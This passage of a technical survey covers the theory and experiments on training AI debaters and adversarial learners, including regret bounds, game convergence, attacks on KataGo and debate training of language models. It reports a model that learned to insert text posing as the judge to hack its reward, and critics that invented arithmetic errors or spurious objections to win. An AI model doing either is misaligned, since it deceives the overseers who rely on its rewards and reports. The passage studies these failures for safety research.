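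The method controls how many outputs a person reviews, but the monitor may still pick the wrong ones. Large errors can also cancel out on average. For example, a system that overestimates a risk by 10 percentage points on half of all questions and underestimates it by 10 points on the rest has an average error of zero. Gradient equilibrium therefore cannot replace low regret in the low-stakes argument, which needs a limit on the losses themselves.

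### Mistakes that cannot be undone

When a single mistake can be disastrous, even a learner with unlimited computing power may be unable to keep regret low. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two possible worlds. In the first, action *a* earns 1 every round, and action *b* leads to a trap state that earns 0 forever. In the second, the actions are swapped. A learner that does not know which world it is in has to guess, so in at least one world its first action has at least an even chance of leading to the trap.

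Most regret bounds avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the world regularly resets. Some define regret so that a learner in a trap counts as successful if it makes the best of what is left. Another option is to let the learner ask for help, but *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that, without further assumptions, a learner must either ask its mentor constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

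Kosoy assumes an advisor who can act in the learner's place. The advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap, and has at least some small fixed chance of taking the best long-term action. The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the advisor behaves, one of which is true. It then proceeds as follows:

1. The learner picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, and works out the best policy if that hypothesis is true.
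2. It follows this policy for a fixed number of rounds. It takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis it still considers possible, the advisor might take the same action. Otherwise it lets the advisor act.
3. Throughout, it updates its beliefs and drops any hypothesis that becomes too improbable. At the end of the interval, it returns to step 1.

Because the advisor never enters a trap, any action the advisor might take is safe. The advisor does not have to be skilful. If there are no traps, even an advisor who acts at random is good enough, and the learner can perform far better than its advisor.

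The guarantee improves as the horizon *H* grows, where *H* is roughly the number of future rounds the learner cares about. Average regret falls in proportion to 1/*H*^(1/4), so cutting it tenfold takes a horizon 10,000 times as long. The number of times the learner needs the advisor grows only as *H*^(1/4), a shrinking fraction of all rounds.

This learner has to calculate exact probabilities for all its hypotheses and find the best policy for each. Training a neural network by gradient descent does neither. The designer also has to set the learner's parameters for a particular horizon in advance. The regret bound grows a little faster than *N*^1.5, where *N* is the number of hypotheses. With a million hypotheses, this factor is a billion, so even if every other factor were 1, the bound would guarantee nothing until the horizon exceeded 10³⁶ rounds. A network with millions of weights can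 represent far more than a million policies.

The more recent *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes the list of hypotheses and allows infinitely many states. The learner asks its mentor for help when a situation is too different from those it has already asked about. This works if the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as good in similar ones. Both the regret compared with the mentor and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of decisions, so the learner gradually becomes self-sufficient.

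But progress can be extremely slow. If it takes *n* numbers to describe a situation, regret grows roughly as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). With *n* = 10, halving the average regret takes about 4 million times as many decisions. The learner also has to measure the similarity of situations perfectly. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

### Bounding danger separately

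A regret bound like Kosoy's guarantees nothing if the learner's hypotheses don't include the truth. She has pointed out that this creates a dangerous range of ability, in which a system is capable of catastrophic damage but doesn't understand its users well enough to know not to cause it. She suggests adding a second requirement that limits danger even when the learner has no accurate model of its users.

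Her measure of danger compares the system with a baseline policy known to be fairly safe. Each runs until some chosen event, and then the best possible policy takes over. Danger is the value achieved with the baseline minus the value achieved with the system.

For example, suppose the event is the arrival of a better AI system. The baseline earns nothing before the event, and the best policy earns 100 afterwards. A system that earns 20 before the event but does damage that reduces later earnings to 60 has a danger of 100 − 80 = 20. A system that earns 5 and damages nothing has a danger of 100 − 105 = −5. Counting what happens after the event prevents a system from looking safe while it destroys future opportunities.

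If a developer could keep danger low in this sense, they would not need to prove that the learner itself is safe. A neural network could suggest actions, each with a formal certificate of safety, and a simple program could check the certificates. People would have to trust the checker, but not the network. They would need a regret bound only to show that the system is useful.

Kosoy argues that such a limit may be feasible because a system can test whether it predicts its users' answers correctly, take only actions that these tests show to be safe, and otherwise follow the baseline. But she sees a possible obstacle if the system relies on debate. It could become sure of how a user would answer a question without being sure that the user would keep that answer after any rebuttal. Her suggestion is a research direction and does not include an algorithm that provably meets the requirement.

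### Training against the worst case

Another way to prevent rare disasters is to search for them during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use an adversary that looks for levels, such as particular mazes, where the agent has high regret. Regret here means how far the agent's expected reward on a level falls short of the best possible, not a total over time. The agent trains on the levels the adversary chooses to minimize its worst-case regret, an objective called minimax regret.

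If the agent gets within 0.01 of the smallest possible worst-case regret, then by their second theorem it loses at most 0.01 on any mix of levels it meets later. This is because the agent can see which level it is on, so some policy is optimal on every level and has a worst-case regret of zero. The mix can be a single level, so the guarantee, unlike a low average error, rules out a policy that performs perfectly on a million levels but fails badly on one.

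The theorem also covers an imperfect adversary. The agent and the adversary play a zero-sum game, and their errors add up. If the agent could reduce its regret by at most 0.01 against the adversary's current levels, and the adversary could raise it by at most 0.05 with different levels, the worst-case regret is at most 0.06. But the adversary must be able to produce the kinds of levels the agent will meet in deployment, and the reward must be correct on them.

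In the experiments, the agents did not always reach this state. The simpler adversary stored high-regret levels drawn from the training mix, and the more advanced one also edited levels to make similar ones. In the maze with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based versions learned the right goal when it conflicted with the wrong one in 1 per cent of training levels, while ordinary training needed about 10 per cent. The best version worked in all three games even when the goals conflicted in only 1 level in 100,000, the lowest non-zero share tested. The weaker versions failed when these levels became too rare.

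The best version used a separate program to calculate the highest possible reward on each level, which developers usually couldn't do. The more practical method used the highest reward the agent had achieved on that level so far. If the agent has never done well on a level, its estimated regret can be close to zero even when another policy would do much better. In the third game, where the mouse collects keys to open chests, the more advanced adversary did worse with this estimate than ordinary training with no adversary.

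## Can gradient methods find the equilibrium of a competitive game?

When an agent trains against an adversary, or a debater trains against a copy of itself, each update to one player changes the other's objective. A method that reliably lowers a fixed loss can therefore move both players away from the equilibrium, even in a very simple game.

### Why the players circle

Suppose one player chooses a number *x* to minimize the product *xy*, while the other chooses *y* to maximize it. The only equilibrium is *x* = *y* = 0, since at any other point at least one player could gain by changing their number. Matching pennies has the same form. If *x* and *y* are the amounts by which each player's probability of heads exceeds one half, the player who wins on a match has an expected payoff of 4*xy*.

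The gradient of *xy* is *y* for the first player and *x* for the second. If both take a gradient step of size η at the same time, then:

new *x* = *x* − η*y*

new *y* = *y* + η*x*

When we square these and add them, the terms in *xy* cancel:

(new *x*)² + (new *y*)² = (1 + η²)(*x*² + *y*²)

Each step therefore multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η². With η = 0.1 the factor is 1.01, so 100 steps multiply the squared distance by about 2.70 and the distance by about 1.64. The gradient is always at right angles to the line to the equilibrium, so each straight step takes the players slightly outside the circle they were on. They go around the equilibrium about once every 63 steps.

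Smaller steps slow this drift but do not reverse it. With η = 0.01, the players need about 1,000 steps to go as far around the equilibrium, and their distance from it grows by 5 per cent. If the players instead take turns, with *y* responding to the new value of *x*, they still do not approach the equilibrium. When they start at *x* = 1 and *y* = 0 with η = 0.1, they stay within 3 per cent of their original distance from it forever.

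### Known remedies

One remedy is to average the players' positions over all the steps. Each step moves *x* by −η times *y*, so the average of *y* over *T* steps is (first *x* − last *x*)/(η*T*), as in gradient equilibrium. Suppose the players start at *x* = 1 and *y* = 0 and take 10,000 steps with η = 0.01. Their last position is 1.65 from the equilibrium, but their average position is within 0.03 of it. Longer runs need smaller steps. With η = 0.1, the spiral would grow so much over 10,000 steps that the average would also be far from the equilibrium.

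The extra-gradient method improves the last position itself. Each player takes a trial step, calculates the gradient there, then uses that gradient to step from the original position. In this game, each step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 for any step size η between 0 and 1. The method needs two gradients per step. The optimistic gradient method needs only one new gradient per step, because it steps along twice the current gradient minus the previous one.

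The standard guarantees for both methods require a convex-concave game, in which the loss is convex in the minimizer's choice and concave in the maximizer's. According to *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the error of the last iterate then shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*, or 1/*T* for accelerated versions. But the last iterate of a closely related method, optimistic exponential weights, can converge arbitrarily slowly in zero-sum games, even though the average of its iterates converges at a rate of 1/*T*.

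Regularization adds a penalty for distance from a reference position. Suppose the penalty in the example is 0.05 times each player's squared distance from their reference, which is *x* = 1 for the first player and *y* = 0 for the second. With η = 0.1 the players now spiral inwards, but they settle about 0.10 from the equilibrium because the penalty pulls them away from it. A stronger penalty makes them settle faster but further from the equilibrium.

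| Method, from distance 1 with η = 0.1 | Distance after 100 steps | Distance after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | 1.64 | 145 |
| Alternating steps | about 1 | about 1 |
| Extra-gradient | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| Simultaneous steps with the penalty | 0.55 | 0.10 |

*NashDreamer* (2026) describes two ways to apply such a penalty to policies. Regularized Nash Dynamics periodically moves the reference to the current policy. In the example above, each reset would bring the players about ten times closer to the equilibrium, and the method provably converges to a Nash equilibrium. Magnetic mirror descent keeps the reference fixed. It is guaranteed to converge only to a quantal response equilibrium, in which players still sometimes choose inferior moves, so some equilibrium error remains however long training lasts.

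### Why averaging does not suit networks

In zero-sum games, low regret brings the players' average strategies to equilibrium, but not necessarily their final strategies. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2023) cites a proof that the final strategies never converge under certain algorithms with the best possible regret, which is of order √*T* over *T* rounds. Developers relying on low regret would therefore have to deploy the average strategy rather than the final one.

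Averaging strategies is easy if each one is a table of probabilities. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Harder Path* that it is not clear how to average strategies represented by neural networks. Averaging the weights doesn't work in general. For example, a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another returns the input unchanged if both weights are 1 or both are −1. Averaging the weights of those two networks gives a network with both weights 0, which returns 0 for every input.

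A developer could average the behaviour exactly by keeping every past version of the network, drawing one at random before each game and using it until the game ends. For a debater, this would mean storing many versions, and any particular answer might come from an early, poor one. The developer could instead train a new network to imitate the mixture, but this would add error, as distillation does in iterated amplification.

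Cai and colleagues found a way to turn average convergence into last-iterate convergence. Each player runs an ordinary learning method in the background but plays the running average of the strategies it recommends. The method needs feedback on its latest recommendation, which nobody played, but the player can calculate this by subtraction because payoffs are linear in each player's strategy. If an action would have earned 0.50 against the average of the opponent's first nine recommendations and 0.52 against the average of the first ten, it would have earned 10 × 0.52 − 9 × 0.50 = 0.70 against the tenth alone. The last strategy played is then the average, and its error falls as log *d*/*T*, where *d* is the number of actions. This works efficiently for games with a manageable list of actions, but a player whose strategy is a neural network still has no simple way to play the average.

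### When the game is not convex-concave

In any zero-sum game, the payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, so a game over mixed strategies is always convex-concave. But gradient descent adjusts the weights of the two players' networks, and the payoff is usually not convex-concave in those weights.

An equilibrium over weights may not exist. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives the example of two players who choose *x* and *y* between 0 and 1. One wants (*x* − *y*)² to be small and the other wants it to be large. The minimizer moves towards the maximizer, who then jumps to the far end. If the players may randomize, there is an equilibrium in which the minimizer chooses one half and the maximizer chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability. A network with random outputs may be able to represent such a mixture. Buhl and colleagues'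 claim that a suitable pair of debaters exists depends on networks being able to do this in debate.

Even when losses are smooth and grow without limit far from the origin, there may be nowhere good for training to stop. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, constructs a game for two players with one number each. Near the origin, both players can lower their losses by moving away from it, while far from the origin steep penalties drive them back. The interaction between the players is zero-sum and keeps them turning. The only point where both gradients are zero is the origin, which is a local maximum of each player's own loss. Any algorithm must therefore do one of four things:

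- diverge until both losses are infinite
- converge to the origin, which is the opposite of what both players want
- stop at a point where a player could still improve by following its gradient
- keep moving forever without settling.

With a single loss, ordinary gradient descent converges to a point with zero gradient under mild conditions. Letcher constructs a zero-sum game in which many existing methods, including extra-gradient and optimistic ones, almost never converge if their steps are small enough. Adding a good resting point to the game does not guarantee convergence, because training may reach that point only from a tiny region of starting positions.

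These results show that no sensible gradient method converges in every smooth two-player game, so a convergence proof for debate would have to use some special property of debate. They do not show that debate training will cycle, and Letcher leaves open whether such behaviour arises in the high-dimensional games that developers care about.

### How hard is the search?

Other results concern computing time. Since a global equilibrium may not exist, Daskalakis and colleagues study approximate local equilibria, where neither player can gain more than ε by moving a short distance. These always exist if the distance is short enough. But when the players' choices have to satisfy joint constraints, finding one is as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class of search problems whose solutions always exist but may take exponentially long to find. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game is equally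 hard.

Daskalakis and colleagues also prove a lower bound that doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about complexity classes. An algorithm that can only query the objective's value and gradient at chosen points may need exponentially many queries in the number of dimensions. By contrast, gradient descent can find an approximate local minimum of a single loss using on the order of *L*/ε queries, where *L* measures how quickly the gradient can change.

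Joint constraints are unusual in machine learning, because one network's weights do not normally limit the other's. In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) prove that the problem remains PPAD-hard without them, when each player can freely set every one of its numbers between 0 and 1. They connect the difficulty with the cycling above. In minimization, the loss measures progress because it falls with every sufficiently small step, but a min-max problem has no such measure in general, because one player's progress is the other's setback.

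These theorems have two practical limits. They concern the worst case, and their proofs construct objectives that encode a computationally hard problem. Daskalakis and colleagues also require finer precision as the number of dimensions grows, so a fixed and fairly coarse precision may be easier to reach. However, an asymptotic guarantee needs a global equilibrium, not just a local one. Daskalakis and colleagues show that deciding whether even an approximate global equilibrium exists is NP-hard, including at a fixed precision, so a developer cannot expect a general proof that training will find one.

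The hardness of computing Nash equilibria in general games is less relevant to debate, because debate is zero-sum. Linear programming can efficiently compute the equilibrium of a zero-sum game that is small enough to write out as a table, but the table for debate would be too large.

### Learning only from wins and losses

The extra-gradient and optimistic methods usually assume that a player learns how well every action would have done. But in debate training, a debater learns only the verdict on the debate that took place, which is an example of what theorists call bandit feedback.

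Fiegel and colleagues prove that bandit feedback makes last-iterate convergence slower than average convergence if the players cannot see each other's moves. Over *T* rounds, the error of the average can fall as *T*^(−1/2), but the error of the last iterate can fall no faster than *T*^(−1/4) if the guarantee also limits how often a run's error is far above the mean across runs. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds for the average and 100 million for the last iterate.

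In matching pennies, if the opponent shows heads 60 per cent of the time, heads earns 0.4 more than tails on average, and a player can soon detect the difference. At 50.1 per cent, the difference is 0.004, and detecting it takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. As one player approaches equilibrium, the other's payoffs therefore carry less information about the game.

Convergence rates have improved since 2023, when the best known rate was *T*^(−1/8), which would require 10¹⁶ rounds for an error of 0.01. Fiegel and colleagues give algorithms that match their lower bound apart from constants and logarithms. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) shows that players who can see each other's moves can recover a rate of *T*^(−1/2). This case is more relevant to debate, because debaters read each other's statements.

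*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) extends the rate of *T*^(−1/4) to games that move between states, as a debate moves from one partial transcript to the next. The previous rate for such games was slightly worse than *T*^(−1/9), so the number of rounds needed for an error of 0.01 falls from about 10¹⁸ to 10⁸. The theorem requires a finite number of states, each of which the players can expect to reach within a fixed time whatever policies they follow. Debate violates this condition, because a debater who never makes a given statement never reaches the transcripts that contain it. Zhang's algorithm also updates its estimates of future reward only after it has an observation from every state, and no training run could visit every possible transcript.

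### Games with too many moves to list

The number of possible replies is the hardest feature of debate for this kind of theory. In his 2023 talk *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, Hazan described debate as a game with perhaps 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies and said none of the algorithms in his own book on the subject were useful for it.

*The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) shows that even an exact best-response oracle gives only limited help in general. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and *N* strategies per player, there are games in which any algorithm using such an oracle needs time of at least order √*N*/log³*N* to get within 1/4 of the equilibrium payoff with probability above 2/3. The paper's own algorithm comes close to this bound, and without an oracle the time would be of order *N*. If the strategies are 1,000-bit replies, *N* is 2¹⁰⁰⁰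 and the lower bound exceeds 10¹⁴⁰ steps. The theorem bounds computing time, although Chen and colleagues describe it as a lower bound on regret.

The proof shows how a perfect best reply can help a player very little. Hazan and Koren treat each strategy as a corner of a many-dimensional cube and give each corner a height. The player who chooses the higher corner wins, so the equilibrium is at the highest corner. Whenever a player asks for the best reply to the strategies seen so far, the oracle returns a corner that is adjacent to one of them and just high enough to beat them all. This reply is correct because no reply can do better than win, but the player climbs only one step at a time, and the path to the highest corner can be exponentially long.

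Random noise removes this trap. Suppose the oracle adds a random bonus to each reply's score before picking the best. Many corners tie because they beat everything the opponent has tried, and the bonuses break the tie at random. The chosen corner typically ranks above about half of the remaining ones, so a player can get close to the highest corner in roughly as many rounds as a reply has bits.

Chen and colleagues use an existing algorithm with this kind of oracle. Its total regret is of order √(*T* ln *N*), so its average regret is of order √(ln *N*/*T*). For 1,000-bit replies, ln *N* is about 693, so an average regret of 0.01 takes 693/0.01², or roughly 7 million rounds, ignoring constants. A computer could feasibly run that many rounds, but the theorem is about one game played repeatedly, so they would all have to be debates on the same question. The guarantee is also for average play.

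### Is a language model such an oracle?

A language model can produce a good reply, but the theorem requires the best of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ replies to the opponent's whole history, after an independent random bonus is added to each reply's score. Sampling text is related to this. If the bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution, picking the reply with the highest total is equivalent to drawing a reply with probability proportional to the exponential of its original score. A language model draws whole replies this way without listing them, and the score of each reply is the logarithm of its probability.

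A model would be a perturbed oracle if the log-probability it gave each reply rose in proportion to what that reply would have earned against the opponent so far. Training for reward with a penalty on predictable text has an optimum of roughly this form. This leaves the original question of whether gradient descent gets close to the optimum, in this case for replies the model has hardly ever tried.

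Chen and colleagues' experiments test a looser version of the idea. Two copies of GPT-3.5 debated 100 reading-comprehension questions, and a third copy judged the debates without seeing the passage. Without training the debaters, the researchers added random noise to the judge's probabilities before showing them to the debaters, made the debaters choose their words more randomly, or did both. With both changes, the judge picked the right answer significantly more often than without noise (*p* = 0.045 in a one-tailed test). This is weak evidence, given that they tried three variants. The noise also differs from the theorem's, because a single random change to the judge's verdict does not give each possible reply its own bonus. Hazan said in the talk that the algorithm was "not yet practical", though he thought the ideas behind it could improve debate.

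### Policy gradients in games with hidden information

Experiments with trained networks are more encouraging than the worst-case theorems. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) studies two-player zero-sum games in which a player lacks some of the opponent's information or both players move at once. A debate in which both sides announce their answers simultaneously is one example. In these games, players often have to randomize, as in rock-paper-scissors, and simple self-play can cycle.

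Many researchers had concluded that ordinary policy-gradient methods such as PPO were unsuitable, so they built neural versions of algorithms with convergence proofs. Those algorithms include fictitious play, which repeatedly trains a best reply to the opponent's average past behaviour, and counterfactual regret minimization, which keeps regret low separately at each decision. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that the ordinary methods only needed suitable settings.

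The study compared seven methods on five games, including liar's dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see the opponent's pieces. The games have between 6 million and 27 million information states, the situations a player can tell apart. For each method and game, the study tested 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds each, then ran the best five combinations again with ten new seeds each. The 7,000 runs took over 345,000 hours of processor time.

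The researchers measured exploitability, which is half the sum of what the two players could gain by switching to a best reply. If exploitability is 0.05, the equilibrium error α is between 0.05 and 0.1. They used programs to calculate exploitability exactly, so the results do not depend on which opponents they tried.

None of the more specialized methods did better than the three generic ones, which were PPO, a variant of PPO, and magnetic mirror descent. All three raise expected reward, limit the size of each update, and reward unpredictable play. Rewarding unpredictable play is a form of regularization, and Rudolph and colleagues used more of it than is usual when a network trains alone. The theory was therefore right about a useful ingredient, but the strength of a method's theoretical guarantee did not predict its results. Regularized Nash Dynamics provably reaches a Nash equilibrium,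 yet its neural version usually did worse than magnetic mirror descent, which has a weaker guarantee.

For some methods, the result also depended on the random seed. In the Hex game, a method that trains best replies to an equilibrium among its earlier policies found an exact equilibrium with some seeds but not with others, under the same settings.

Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have proved their hypothesis. Four of their five games are similar, they tested only one method from each specialized family, and every run stopped after 10 million steps, when exploitability still seemed to be falling. Their games are also tiny compared with debate. In a game too large for anyone to calculate the best reply, such as Go, a network can win almost every ordinary match and still lose to an opponent trained to exploit its weaknesses.

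## How far from optimal are systems that have actually been trained?

KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human player. Irving and colleagues hoped that this kind of self-play could find approximate equilibria in debate. Go is also easier to study than debate, because experimenters can easily play thousands of games.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

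Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program only to beat KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by exploiting a weakness in KataGo's play rather than by playing Go well. It lures KataGo into surrounding a small group of stones with a ring, then surrounds the ring. KataGo reacts too late to save the ring. The attack also beats other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts can learn to carry it out without a computer's help.

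We can convert the win rate into an equilibrium error, α, by scoring a win as 1 and a loss as 0 and assigning colours at random. Two copies of KataGo then score 0.5 each on average. A player who switches from KataGo to the attacking program scores more than 0.97, so α is at least 0.47. The highest possible value is 0.5, the error of a program that always resigns on its first move. On this scale KataGo is almost as far from equilibrium as a program can be, although it beats the best human players in ordinary games.

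The two facts are compatible because α depends only on the best available reply. KataGo had played a vast number of games against versions of itself, but those opponents seldom steered it into the positions where it makes mistakes, so training had few chances to correct them. Similarly, Bob in prover-estimator debate might defeat almost every argument he met in training and still lose to one unusual kind of dishonest argument.

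Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. In 2024 Tseng and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly: extra training on hand-made positions of this kind, repeated rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to train, and a vision transformer in place of the usual network design. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

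| Program under attack | Attacker's win rate | Equilibrium error α |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in the original study | over 97% | at least 0.47 |
| Extra training on hand-made positions | 91% | at least 0.41 |
| Repeated rounds of attack and defence | 81% | at least 0.31 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | at least 0.28 |

These figures are lower bounds, because a better attacker may exist. They also do not rank the defences reliably, because each depends on how good an attacker the researchers happened to find. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring, so the defenders had learned to counter particular versions of it but not the ring in general.

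### Training language models to debate

Most early experiments on debate used language models that had not been trained to debate, so the experiments tested the judge more than the learner. In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues trained the debaters. Two debaters argued about reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers, each defending an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. The researchers used direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce the better of two speeches, in this case the one the judge scored higher. The judge's accuracy rose by about four percentage points. Because the debaters did not choose their answers, the experiment could not show whether debate teaches a system to answer correctly.

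Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the system choose. They used reinforcement learning on competition-style mathematics problems, with one network from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class in both roles:

1. Alice solves a problem and states a final answer.
2. Bob reads the solution and writes a critique of limited length.
3. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is right. Her reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob gets the rest.

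The judge never changed during debate training, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results. They compared debate with a baseline in which the judge saw only Alice's solution, and with training that rewarded Alice for correct answers. On new problems, accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent for the baseline, 74.7 per cent for debate and 77.3 per cent with correct answers as the reward. Debate therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers.

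More importantly, Alice's reward in the baseline kept rising after the peak while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments posing as the judge, and by 30 per cent of the way through training she did this in about 90 per cent of her solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The baseline was moving closer to the ideal learner's optimum for its objective while getting worse at mathematics. With Bob present, accuracy stayed near its peak.

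Kenton and colleagues also checked whether the players were still improving. They set each player against opponents from slightly earlier and slightly later in training, because the win rate between current versions stays level if both improve at the same pace. Alice improved until about 40 per cent of the way through training and Bob until about 25 per cent. After that neither improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear cycling.

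This is encouraging, since gradient methods can cycle forever even in very simple games, but the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's to keep two-player training stable. They also had to limit the length of critiques. Without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless the designer restricts them.

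Comparing neighbouring versions covers only opponents that the training run produced, so it does not measure α. KataGo's record against such opponents did not reveal its vulnerability to the ring attack. To estimate how much a debater could still gain, the researchers would have had to freeze one player and train a new opponent against it, as Wang and colleagues did.

A level training curve is also weak evidence of optimality because learning can stall and then resume. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) tracks the regret of a small agent that learns to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. It then headed for the top left region by a fixed route, passing through the cheese when it could. In a third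 phase, it went straight to the cheese. Regret fell in steps, so a developer who mistook the middle phase for the end of training would have deployed an agent that often went to the wrong place.

### Room for improvement in the critic

Bob's reward stopped rising early, so Kenton and colleagues tested whether he could do better. They fixed Alice's solutions and used the correct answers to train Bob. He learned to say accurately whether a solution was right, but he improved slowly when trained to convince the judge of the true verdict. Debate training had therefore not fully turned Bob's ability to recognize correct solutions into useful critiques. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy for him to learn from.

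Training led to similar results from different starting instructions. When the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers, she started with much lower accuracy, but training overrode the instruction and she reached a similar peak. Bob ended up pointing out steps that Alice had skipped and quibbling about the wording of problems, whether he was instructed to confirm correct solutions or to argue against every solution. If training often got stuck at the nearest local optimum, we would expect different instructions to produce more lasting differences.

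The exception was a judge that the researchers had weakened by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. A Bob instructed to mislead this judge kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, because the judge believed him and he had little to gain by stopping. A better optimizer would not have helped, because the fault lay in what the judge rewarded. Adding a turn for Alice to reply to the critique did help. Accuracy with the weakened judge was then nearly the same as with the standard judge and no reply from Alice.

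Other recent work is less favourable to critics. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on an easier set of mathematics problems, also with a weaker model as judge. The debaters had nearly mastered the problems before training, so Wells and colleagues limited their reasoning to 768 tokens. Accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training by sampling several speeches and keeping the best. A round of criticism improved accuracy, but optimizing the critic through self-play added little.

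*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) avoids the problem of persuasion by rewarding a model for correct final answers, both when it works alone and when it sees conflicting solutions. This may make the model better at discussion, but because it doesn't compete for a judge's verdict, the results provide little evidence about whether training can find an equilibrium of the debate game.

Li and colleagues point out that developers already use a debate-like method at large scale to train models in mathematics. In a 2025 system from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Shao and colleagues trained a critic to predict the scores that human experts gave to proofs. A critic could predict the right score while inventing flaws to justify it, so they trained another model to check whether the flaws were real and added its assessment to the critic's reward. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to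 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the predicted scores remained as accurate as before. They then used the critic to reward a model that writes proofs.

The quality figure may be too high because it comes from the same checking model that supplied part of the reward. The result still suggests that a critic can learn to find real flaws when experts have scored enough examples. We can't infer from it how close the models were to an equilibrium, because training rewarded the critic and its checker for agreeing with experts rather than for defeating an opponent.

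### What training never tries

A debater can learn a winning reply only if it sometimes produces one. In the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, the model answers each question several times, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. If all the answers score the same, the model learns nothing from that question. Suppose a model finds the right answer once in 10,000 attempts and makes 16 attempts each time the question comes up. The chance that at least one is right is about 0.16 per cent, so on average the question must come up about 625 times before the model has a success to learn from.

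Researchers study this limit with a measure called pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is right. Suppose an untrained model has a 2 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while a trained model always solves the same 60 per cent of problems and never solves the rest. As the number of attempts per problem rises from one to 200, the untrained model's score rises from 2 to 98 per cent, while the trained model's stays at 60 per cent.

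In 2025 Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in real models. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models at mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when each had one attempt at a problem, but worse when each had many. They concluded that this training mostly helped models find solutions they could already produce in fewer attempts. They also compared six training algorithms and judged all of them far from optimal at exploiting what the original model could do.

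One objection to this measure is that it counts lucky guesses as successes. Some mathematics competitions accept only whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right answer 63 per cent of the time. When Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if the reasoning was also correct, the trained models stayed ahead even with many attempts.

Another reply is that the runs were too short and too narrow. Also in 2025, Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some tasks that the original failed no matter how many attempts it was given. To keep the model exploring, they penalized distance from a reference policy and periodically reset the reference to the current policy, much as Regularized Nash Dynamics does in games.

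The original model therefore does not set a fixed limit, but training can still narrow the range of solutions. *MS-TTRL* (2026) cites further studies in which success with one attempt rose while success with many attempts fell. It lists several remedies, such as rewarding a whole group of attempts if any of them succeeds. This narrowing is a concern for debate because a critic that concentrates on a few reliable objections may stop producing the rare one needed to answer a new dishonest argument.

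### Common habits spread first

Even when a model does sometimes produce the best behaviour, it may learn it very slowly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula, inspired by population genetics, for how reinforcement learning spreads a behaviour. Let π be the share of answers that show the behaviour, and *L* its log-odds, ln(π/(1 − π)). Let *g* be the reward advantage of these answers over the alternatives, in standard deviations, and *c* a constant that depends on the training set-up. Then:

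rate of change of *L* ≈ *c* × *g* × π × (1 − π)

The equation includes the factor π because only answers that show the behaviour push the model towards it. We can solve the equation for the time a behaviour takes to reach half of all answers. For the table, we set *c* so that a behaviour with advantage *g* takes 100 batches to reach that point if it starts in 10 per cent of answers.

| Share of answers at the start | Batches to reach half, advantage *g* | Batches to reach half, advantage 2*g* |
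|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 50 |
| 1% | about 810 | about 410 |
| 0.1% | about 7,600 | about 3,800 |

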